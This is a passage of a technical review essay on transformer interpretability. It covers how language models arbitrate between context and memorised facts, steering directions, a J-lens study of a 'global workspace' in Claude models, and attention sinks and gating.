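Even in GPT-2 small, some heads work with both the context and what the model learned in training. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that carry a country's name to the last token when the model has to name the capital. One of them can turn the country into its capital by itself, even when its only input is the starting vector for the country's name. The other has no such knowledge in its weights. It only moves information and is also active in tasks that depend entirely on the context,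 so calling it a memory head because it helps with capitals would be misleading.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) rejects the division of heads into context heads and memory heads across a wider range of conflicts and datasets. It argues that information from the context and from training is in superposition, so a single head can contribute to both answers. The role-swapping heads described in *Memory vs. Context?* also come from this paper, and removing one of them can't reliably favour the same source each time.

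A recent test of PH3 fits this. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied PH3 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using real questions and altered passages. It raised the share of answers from memory from 33.7 to 48.3 per cent, and the share from the context from 49.4 to 52.4 per cent. These gains are far smaller than those Jin and colleagues reported, but the comparison is loose because the models and questions differ and Lou and colleagues ran PH3 as a competitor to their own method.

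### A direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues looked for what determines which of the two answers the model gives, rather than for the attention heads that produce the answer. Their task presents the same passage and question twice, once with an instruction such as "Ignore the context in answering the query" and once with an instruction to consider only the context. A passage might say that Tehran is the capital of Madagascar. The model scores a point only if it answers both versions correctly, so a model that always follows the context gets zero. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it followed these instructions reliably.

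They then searched for the layers where the instruction takes effect. The model has 32 layers, which makes more than four billion possible combinations, so they narrowed the range step by step:

1. They took two runs that differed only in the instruction and copied the outputs of the attention heads at the last token from one run into the other.
2. They looked for a small range of layers in which this was enough to switch the answer. Layers 12 to 16 were enough in both directions.
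3. They decoded the residual stream after each layer to see when the answer appeared. When they switched the model to the context's answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24.

Unless the decoding method missed it, the context's answer was therefore not yet in the vector after layers 12 to 16. Those layers must have passed on which source to use, and later layers produced the matching answer. In further patching experiments, Minder and colleagues could not transfer either kind of answer properly without layer 24. They suggest that this layer reads the chosen source and loads the answer accordingly.

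If the choice is a single yes-or-no matter, one direction might be enough to represent it. Let h be the residual stream vector at the last token after layer 16, and let u be a vector of length 1. The dot product h · u measures how far h extends along u. One can replace this part of h and leave the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu

If h · u is 2, for instance, setting c to −6 subtracts 8u from h and leaves the part of h at right angles to u unchanged. To find u, Minder and colleagues took c from the run with the opposite instruction and adjusted u to make the answer switch as often as possible. They kept the model's weights fixed.

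The main test removed the instruction from the prompt and set c by hand, to 6 for answers from the context and −6 for answers from memory. The two versions of each prompt were then identical, so only c could determine which source the model used. With this change to one direction in one layer, the fine-tuned model answered both versions correctly in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instruction.

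The direction also worked in versions of Llama other than the one it was found in. The ordinary instruction-following version, which had no training on the task, reached 73 per cent, well above its own score with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored zero by itself, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it did even better under this intervention than the fine-tuned model. These transfers suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to use a control it already had. One exception was a base model fine-tuned for the task, on which the direction had relatively little effect.

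To test whether a model also uses the direction when nobody sets it by hand, Minder and colleagues measured h · u with the written instructions in the prompt. Versions of the model with a larger gap between the values for the two instructions tended to perform the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. They also found directions that give the same kind of control in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, though each model family has its own direction and needs its own values of c.

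The direction only partly passes the test of generality. It also worked for arithmetic and for questions that need a further step of reasoning, but all the models did better when they could copy the answer. If the prompt states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model only has to copy the 7. If it states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is now 4. As for specificity, Minder and colleagues leave for future work whether the direction also affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general.

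### How one direction and many heads fit together

The studies of heads and the study of the direction mostly describe different stages of the same process. In Llama, attention in layers 12 to 16 writes the choice between context and memory into the residual stream. The memory and context heads that Jin and colleagues found in their models act in the later layers, where the answers appear. One direction can therefore set a preference that many heads implement.

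This could make single heads look unimportant. Suppose 20 later heads read the direction, and each raises the score of "London" relative to "Warsaw" by 0.2. Removing one head changes the difference between the scores by only 0.2, but setting the direction changes it by 4, which multiplies the probability of "London" relative to "Warsaw" by about 55. Removing all 20 heads would also have a large effect, even though none of them determines which answer is favored.

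This explanation is consistent with mixed heads, which carry both answers. Such a head could strengthen whichever answer the direction favors, so its role would appear to change from prompt to prompt. But the experiments on the direction changed whole layers or the final answer and did not measure how individual heads responded. If the explanation is right, setting the direction by hand should make the same heads switch from one answer to the other.

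The direction may be part of the request that Variengien and Winsor moved between prompts, which the model also held at the last token, around its middle layers. An instruction to ignore the context is part of what the prompt asks for, so it would make sense for the model to hold it there too. This leaves open whether the direction matters as much when the prompt doesn't mention the choice between context and memory.

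### Conflicts without an instruction

People rarely tell a model which source to trust. Minder and colleagues' intervention worked on prompts without such an instruction, so setting h · u can influence which source the model follows. That doesn't show that the value the model computes on its own determines its answer to these prompts.

Lou and colleagues, whose paper dates from October 2026, started from conflicts without instructions. They recorded a model's residual stream at the last token for a question alone and for the same question after a false passage. At the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, they computed

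v = (average for the question alone) − (average for the passage and question)

and then added a multiple of v to the vector for a new prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should favour memory and a negative one the context. The table shows results on NQ-Swap, a set of real questions with altered passages. It also includes Lou and colleagues' test of the method developed by Minder and colleagues. An output counts only if it names one candidate answer and not the other.

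| Model | Memory: unchanged | Memory: Minder | Memory: Lou | Context: unchanged | Context: Minder | Context: Lou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

Both methods shifted answers as intended in every model, while directions from random splits of the data had almost no effect. But neither method came close to full control. On Llama, Minder and colleagues' method shifted answers by 20 percentage points towards memory and only 3 towards the context. The 83 per cent in their own study is not directly comparable, because that study used different passages and scoring.

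Steering a model towards its memory worked in one of Lou and colleagues' examples but failed in another. When a passage gave a false date for the first appearance of the Ninja Turtles, Llama at first answered "1999". With more steering towards memory, it wrote that the first comic came out in 1984, "not 1999", and with still more it answered only "1984". In the other example, the prompt placed the George V Coast in Africa, and the model kept answering "Africa" instead of "Antarctica" however strongly the researchers steered it.

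It is less clear what their direction represents. When α is 1, adding v turns the average vector for prompts with a false passage into the average for prompts with only the question. Steering towards memory could therefore work by making the model behave as if there were no passage, without changing how it weighs one source against another.

Lou and colleagues' controls partly support this alternative. They computed a second direction by comparing questions alone with questions after an irrelevant passage, so there was no conflict. On ParaConflict, a set of synthetic factual conflicts, the original direction raised memory's share of answers from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent, and the second direction raised it to 74.0. Across four datasets, the second direction produced about half to four-fifths of the original's gain towards memory. Steering towards the context depended more on real conflict. On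 ParaConflict, the original direction raised the context's share from 81.7 to 96.5 per cent, but the second raised it only to 83.2. Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction captures more than sensitivity to context. That seems right for steering towards the context, but a direction computed without any conflict reproduces much of the effect towards memory.

Steering towards memory also caused errors on questions that came with no conflicting passage and that the model always answered correctly without steering. Accuracy on these questions fell to between 80.8 and 98.0 per cent, depending on the dataset. A control that only favoured memory should not change these answers, since there is no false passage to resist. The direction must therefore affect something else as well, at least at the strengths that Lou and colleagues used.

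They also applied the direction from NQ-Swap to tasks that require the model to use retrieved documents, long conversations or explicit rules. On RGB, a test where the model should follow false retrieved documents, Llama's score rose from 62 to 82. Most other gains were small, such as from 33.6 to 35.0 on an instruction-following test. Lou and colleagues take the results as evidence of a general preference for external information. However, when analysing individual cases, they attribute corrected answers to positive values of α, which they define elsewhere as steering towards memory. Until they explain this, the gains are weak evidence that the direction makes models rely more on their context.

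It is also unknown whether the two studies found the same direction. In Llama, Lou and colleagues intervened after layer 10, and Minder and colleagues intervened after layer 16. Lou and colleagues report similarities between 0.87 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, but they compared only their own directions with one another.

Without steering, the model's choice between context and memory depends on the content of the prompt. As Lou and colleagues strengthened the evidence for the false answer from 1 to 8 on their scale, the share of answers that Llama gave from memory fell from 33.7 to 17.1 per cent. The share was 42.6 per cent on easy questions and 12.4 per cent on hard ones. Steering raised the share on hard questions to 49.8 per cent, so the model often still had the known answer available when it gave the false one. These results and Yu and colleagues' findings on word frequency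 suggest that the strength of each source affects the choice, even when the prompt contains no instruction to use either.

A direction could be involved in this choice in two ways. It might determine which source the model uses before the model produces an answer, as seems to happen with an explicit instruction. Or the two candidate answers might compete, with the direction reflecting which one is ahead. Setting the direction by hand could change the answer in either case, so a changed answer would not show which explanation is right. To distinguish them, researchers could compare uninstructed prompts that a model answers from memory with similar ones that it answers from the context. If the direction determines the source, its value should differ between the two groups before either answer appears in the residual stream, and swapping only that value between prompts should switch which source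 the model uses for each.

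## Is there a shared workspace through which context is used?

The direction that Minder and colleagues found encodes a single choice, but most uses of context also require the model to pass on content. If a text is about France, one question may be about the country's capital and another about its language. The components that supply these answers all need the country as input. The model could write "France" once, in a shared format that all of them can read.

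The idea that the mind has a shared workspace is known as global workspace theory and goes back to Bernard Baars in the 1980s. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the theory assumes the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, language or movement, which work quickly and largely independently. The workspace temporarily holds a selected piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so that any processor can act on it. It has room for very little, so the contents compete for entry. The theory is meant to explain which of the brain's contents are conscious. For a language model, a narrower question is whether many processes read from a small set of representations, and which tasks depend on that set.

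### Reading a vector by what it could make the model say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for such representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began with representations that the model could put into words. To find them, they developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the words the model produces now or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute a matrix

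J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ at token t, and h(final, t′) is the vector after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction stands for a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, which records how much each entry of the final vector changes when one slightly changes each entry of the earlier vector. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in a thousand passages of 128 tokens. To read a vector h, they calculate

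lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that converts the last vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of tokens. An activation can favour a word for reasons peculiar to one text, and the averaging removes most such effects.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Its output contained only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven".

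The method gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce practically any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to combinations of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the combination of this kind that is closest to it, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

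In roughly the first third of Sonnet's layers, the lens returned mostly noise. In the last few, it returned the token the model was about to write. The researchers count only the layers in between as the workspace.

### Swapping one concept for another

The lens reads an activation, but a concept can appear in the readout without the model using it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging concepts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can answer "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To exchange it for "ant", they estimated the amounts s and a of the two J-lens vectors in the activation h and swapped them:

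h′ = h + (a − s)(v_spider − v_ant)

If s is 3 and a is 0.5, for example, this removes 2.5 units of the spider vector and adds 2.5 units of the ant vector. Everything else in h stays the same. With this change made at every token, the model answered "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are larger. In another example, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". Its line originally ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

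The later layers seem to combine the swapped-in concept with the question instead of relaying a finished answer. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent. Both swaps should take effect at the same layers if the results arose because the concept vectors already contained part of the answer. For example, the vector for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", or "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for things French, so that swapping countries would directly insert part of the new capital.

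The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then swapped the parts inside and outside the J-space separately on 90 prompts.

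| What they swapped | Answers that switched (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60 |
| The J-space part of the averaged vector | 61 |
| The part outside the J-space | 28 |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6 |

The lens selects directions for their influence on the model's words, so one would expect the J-space part to have an unusually large effect for its size. The last row is more informative because it shows that the part outside the J-space lost most of its effect when it could no longer change the J-space. That part evidently works largely by changing the J-space in later layers.

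### One concept, several questions

A broadcast format has to serve many different operations. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one item. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

The full test used countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions about each kind and twelve swaps per question. The new answer came first in only 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At the original strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, none of 48 for numbers, and 34 of 96 for months and animals together.

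Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may work with small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them inside it in a way that doesn't match the vectors for individual number tokens. In most failed trials, the model still gave the right answer for the original item, so it must have had access to that item in some other form. The experiment is good evidence of broadcasting for countries, but it does not show that every operation on an item from the context reads from the J-space.

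### How much it holds

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the activations' variance. In the workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. Dehaene and Naccache point out that this seems high compared with human working memory, which is usually estimated at three or four items. But several vectors can belong to one idea. After the model had read only "shark", its readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

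In a better test of capacity, the model read lists of 80 words, and a word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. It was presumably representing the category rather than remembering each word. When the list changed category, the old words disappeared from the readout within a few words.

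The words that disappear from the readout remain in the KV cache, where later heads can still retrieve them. So the limit applies to what is active at one position, not to how much of the context the model can retrieve. It could matter for a question that requires combining many unrelated items at once, but the experiment didn't test this, because the model read the lists without having to answer questions about them.

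The researchers found some direct evidence of competition when they asked the model to concentrate on two things while copying a sentence. Citrus fruits and farm animals appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. Citrus fruits and a calculation appeared together only 9 per cent of the time, compared with the 29 per cent expected by chance. The calculation's result reached the top five of the readout in 72 per cent of responses, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only task.

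### What the model can do without it

If all use of context depended on the workspace, removing its contents should make the model unable to answer questions about a text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the intact model's ten most probable next tokens, to disrupt internal reasoning rather than the output.

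The heaviest ablation reduced Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet's scores for analogies, translation, summaries and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of the smaller Haiku model. But Sonnet did about as well as before on judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding the phrase in a passage that answers a question (the SQuAD test).

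Plain retrieval from the context therefore doesn't seem to need the J-space. Without it, the model can still find and copy a phrase, but has trouble inferring something unstated and then working with the result. However, SQuAD passages are only a paragraph long, and their questions often share words with the answer's sentence. The ablation also spared the tokens that the model was about to write, so the vector for the extracted phrase may still have been in place when it was needed. The experiment shows only that extraction can do without the rest of the J-space's leading contents.

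A comparison with retrieval heads supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that masking those heads disrupted copying and written reasoning but did little harm to direct answers. With the J-space contents removed, the model could still copy, and its performance on school mathematics problems fell much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the workspace. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that retrieval heads and the J-space do different jobs.

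Preliminary results that Dehaene and Naccache mention may complicate this. They had suggested adapting a conditioning experiment used on people and animals, and Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For instance, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of other words in between. Ablating the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The commentary includes no figures. Besides finding "violin", the model has to learn the rule that links it to "river" and apply that rule across the distractors. If the result holds up, it would be worth testing whether the model fails to retrieve the first word or fails to apply the rule.

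The same piece of information can also be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readout regardless of the task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages. A model can evidently continue a text in its language without using the representation it relies on to answer questions about that language.

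### The heads that pass it on

The contents of the J-space can reach later tokens only if attention heads carry them. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to look for heads suited to this, measuring how strongly each head transmits J-lens vectors and how closely each output vector resembles its input. They call the top 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads". They found no comparably distinct group for the control directions.

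To test these heads, they added the J-lens vector for a word, such as "lightning", to the model's activations at the user's message. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The intact model named the added word at a rate of 0.54. Ablating the broadcast heads lowered the rate to 0.09, while ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The added word did not appear in the text, so the model could not have copied it from there.

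On ordinary text, removing the broadcast heads changed the model's most probable next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. Removing them affected the J-space more. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the readout remained, compared with 86 per cent when random heads were removed. These heads are important for carrying some contents of the J-space to later tokens, but the model can predict most text without them. Since most next tokens depend mainly on nearby words, the 5 per cent figure is weak evidence about tasks that depend on distant information. The experiments also don't show whether any of these heads are the retrieval heads or function-vector heads described earlier.

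MLPs also seem to respond more strongly to the same contents. In the workspace layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. It amplified the directions that single neurons write barely more than random ones. One would expect this of a format that many components read, but the researchers tested each vector alone, without the activity that would normally surround it.

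### What decides what gets in

A shared format makes content available, but something else may determine which content enters it. In global workspace theory, too, the workspace is distinct from the attention that helps select its contents, so it is not the same as the central executive.

Instructions have some influence on what enters Claude's J-space. While the model copied an unrelated sentence, the lens almost never showed a concept that the prompt hadn't mentioned. When the model was told to concentrate on the concept, it appeared in the readout in many trials. But on two of the three tasks, merely mentioning the concept worked nearly as well, and telling the model not to think about it had almost the same effect as mentioning it. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task was more effective at keeping it out. Mentioned concepts seem to have a general tendency to enter the J-space,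 which some wordings can weaken, rather than being let in or kept out by command.

In a cleaner test, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same passage after two different questions. One asked for the next word, which was an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech that word would be. The model answered both correctly, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only after the second question. The result was similar for line length, which the model needs to track to break lines at the right width. No numbers appeared in the J-space when the model simply continued the text. Numbers appeared at many tokens when it was asked for the number of characters, and even more appeared when it had to give the first letter of that number, which requires a further step.

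In these part-of-speech experiments, the question came before the passage, so the model selected information for the workspace as it processed the passage. Sen Sharma and colleagues' model similarly marked the fruit in a list when the question came first.

Another experiment shows that an instruction can change the J-space without changing the rest of the model's representation of the text. The researchers presented JavaScript code and told the model to imagine that it was Python. They measured how strongly "Python" appeared in the lens, and also trained a probe to detect Python code and removed the probe's J-space component. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction typically raised the lens measure by several standard deviations but left the probe's reading within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe's reading by three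 to six standard deviations.

These results show that the task helps determine what enters the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues state that they have not identified the mechanism. It might be a small group of heads that reads the instruction, or many heads that each respond to a different kind of question, and both are compatible with a shared format.

Some contents of the workspace act as control signals for later layers. In one task, the prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. It also included whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and instructions to decide whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", whichever fitted the outcome. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad versions of the prompt reversed the model's choice in both directions.

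Another test examined whether the model could hold back a word. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. On 63 such items, removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name that concept. But when the model was supposed to avoid the concept, it named it about five times as often as it did with the vector intact. The model evidently needs this early representation to suppress the word, though it can still produce the word without the representation.

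"Switch" and "France" are still specific to their tasks. These experiments show that the workspace can carry a decision to the components that act on it, but not that the workspace makes the decision. This role makes the workspace important for how a model uses context.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens may overlook the signals that direct attention, because it averages each activation's effects over many texts. Suppose one direction raises the score of "jam" by 0.5 in every text. Another direction is a pointer to the second item in a list, like those that Prakash and colleagues describe. It raises the score of "jam" by 5 in the one text in a thousand where jam is the second item, and raises the scores of other words elsewhere. The pointer's average effect on "jam" is 0.005, so the lens would associate "jam" with the first direction a hundred times more strongly, even though the pointer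 has ten times the effect where it applies.

Comparisons by Gurnee and colleagues fit this reasoning. They found similar results with a version of the lens that ignored any effect an activation has on where later heads attend, so the method can find most of what it finds without information about attention. They also compared J-lens vectors with the weights of attention heads. The vectors matched the value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies, much better than the query and key matrices, which determine where it reads, though the match with queries and keys was still better than for random directions. They conclude that the signals that determine where to attend are somewhat less aligned with the J-space than the content being moved. This may be true of the model, but the averaging would push the measurement in the same direction.

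To find out, one could repeat the experiment in which Variengien and Winsor moved a request from one prompt to another, but keep the J-space part of the moved vector at its original value. If the request still transferred, the model would be storing it outside the J-space.

The lens's readout is also just a list of separate words. For the prompt about Anna's cat and Ben's dog, it might show "cat" and "dog" without showing which pet belongs to whom. Binding IDs and ordering IDs may be in the same activations, but no word in the vocabulary obviously names them. The researchers acknowledge that the lens does not capture how concepts are bound together.

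The lens can miss even an ordinary concept if its name spans several tokens. For "photosynthesis", it found only the fragment "phot". The researchers partly solved this problem by having the model read passages that led up to a given word and deriving a direction for the word from the average activation just before it. Swapping the directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven then changed the nationality that the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, this method sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

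Nearly all these results come from large commercial models, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small ones also have a workspace. If the J-lens predicted the next token poorly in a small model, that would not be evidence that the model has no workspace. Through most of Sonnet's layers, the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final conversion into token scores directly to an earlier layer. But the J-lens was better at revealing known intermediate steps, and swaps along its vectors changed the answers more often. It would be better evidence against a workspace if the J-lens failed to find the intermediate steps of problems that the small model solves correctly.

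### Ignition, dedicated units and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, regard the J-space as closely analogous to the brain's workspace but name several differences. Some of their objections led to new experiments while the Anthropic researchers were revising their paper.

The first objection concerns ignition, in which information in the brain enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes enters and sometimes doesn't, but it rarely enters partially. In their first draft, they objected that the Anthropic paper had not shown ignition in a language model.

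Gurnee and colleagues responded by mixing the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserting the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From around the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the model settled on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

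This resembles ignition, but the part of the activation outside the J-space also switched, slightly later and less sharply, so the abrupt change is not specific to the workspace. It could also have a simpler cause, since a model trained only on real words may turn an unfamiliar mixture into the nearest real word, whether or not the two words compete for a shared resource.

The J-space also differs from the workspace in the theory, which predicts dedicated neurons in the brain with long fibres that connect distant regions. The J-space has no neurons of its own, and its vectors are patterns across the same residual stream that carries everything else. Dehaene and Naccache consider such details largely irrelevant to whether machines can achieve conscious processing, but the details matter to anyone looking for a controller. A search for a few essential neurons could miss the J-space entirely,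 because its contents depend on the pattern of activity. The broadcast heads are the closest thing to dedicated parts, but they carry the contents between tokens and don't hold them.

The last difference is recurrence. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops, in which later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones. A transformer computes each token in a single pass through its layers, so a late layer cannot feed back to an earlier layer at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a series of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers. For example, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

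Attention to earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit. If a result is first computed in a late layer, the early layers at the next token can use it only if the model has written it out as text.

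## How much is decided by the architecture and by the software around the model?

A transformer's design prevents it from feeding a late result back to an early layer, and training can't change that. Designers also choose how far each layer can attend, how wide its heads are and whether a head can contribute nothing. Once the model is in use, software outside it determines which text it receives. These choices all limit what the learned mechanisms can select or retrieve.

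### A head with nothing to read

The softmax gives each head weights that sum to one, so an ordinary head can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 tokens and none of them is relevant. If every score is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 unrelated values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 10 and the rest stay at 0, the first token gets 96 per cent of the weight. As long as its value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If another token were relevant and scored 14, it would still get 98 per cent of the weight.

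In trained models, the first token acts as an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token's values are unusually small. Its keys are also small, but they point in a direction close to the queries, so its attention scores are still high.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works almost like an if-else statement. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Most heads are less clear-cut. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, the median head put at least 90 per cent of its attention on sinks at only 3.8 per cent of tokens, so sinks more often weaken a head's output than switch it off. In the two layers Oskin tested, spreading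 a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens hurt the model more than switching the head off.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every head copies information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change at one token can affect another after L layers:

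influence ≤ C × (sum over all routes of w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)

A route passes from the first token to the second in L steps. Each w is the attention along one step, with an allowance for information that stays in place, and C is a constant. Suppose a route has two steps, each with a weight of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If sinks take 80 per cent of the attention at each step, each weight falls to 0.1 and the product to 0.01. This calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a token has on where later heads attend.

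Several experiments fit the argument. When Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's activations if they had removed the special token at the start. Small models they trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts did develop them. Sinks were also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46 per cent of heads gave the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 78 per cent of heads in the 405-billion-parameter model.

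They go further and call sinks necessary for learning to use long contexts. In a small model that had always seen the special token first, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. But the unfamiliar input could account for some of that increase. A better test is to give heads another way to produce little or no output and see whether they still need sinks.

### Building in an off switch

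In 2025, OpenAI released two open models with such an alternative, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each head has a learned number b, which appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

The weights can now sum to less than one. If b is 10 and all 1,000 tokens have a score of 0, their weights sum to about 0.04.

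Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tested this term in a 32-billion-parameter model in which many layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, without the term and 58.3 with it. A version with full attention in every layer scored 57.3.

Sinks can still form when a model has this term. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found them at the first token in gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. It suggests this happens because the learned term has no value vector, so a head that needs to add a constant vector may still use the first token.

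Activations in earlier layers also affect how strong these sinks are. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) shifted gpt-oss's activations at layer 10 in opposite directions along a single line. Average sink strength across three later layers differed by 0.056 between the two shifts, and the difference had the same sign for all 30 prompts. The effect is small, but it suggests that learned signals can influence how much a later head reads even when the design includes an off switch.

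Gated attention lets the head read as usual and then scales what it has read. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

output′ = output × σ(xW)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream vector at the current token, W is a learned matrix and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.1 removes 90 per cent of the output. Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model to find out which features of the gate matter.

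| Type of gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7 |
| Separate gate for every entry of a head's output | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| One gate per head | 0.17 | 7.3 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 0.34 | 36.4 |
| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1 |

Attention to the first token almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could close almost completely. This is good evidence that sinks mainly serve to switch heads off. The model with the best gate also predicted text better than the model without one, which counts against the claim that sinks themselves are necessary. Barbero and colleagues could still be right that a model needs some way to limit mixing, because a gate also limits it.

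In a smaller model, the gate hardly affected long-context retrieval at the lengths used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the ungated version scored 79.5 on RULER and the gated one 79.8. Qiu and colleagues then adjusted the position encoding to extend both versions to 128,000 tokens, where the ungated version scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. They suspect that sinks fail to adapt to the new encoding, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

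*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next and related models have since adopted the gate. The models' designers give each head a gate, but the model computes the gate's value from the residual stream at every token, so what the model has learned still determines when a head contributes.

### Layers that see only nearby text

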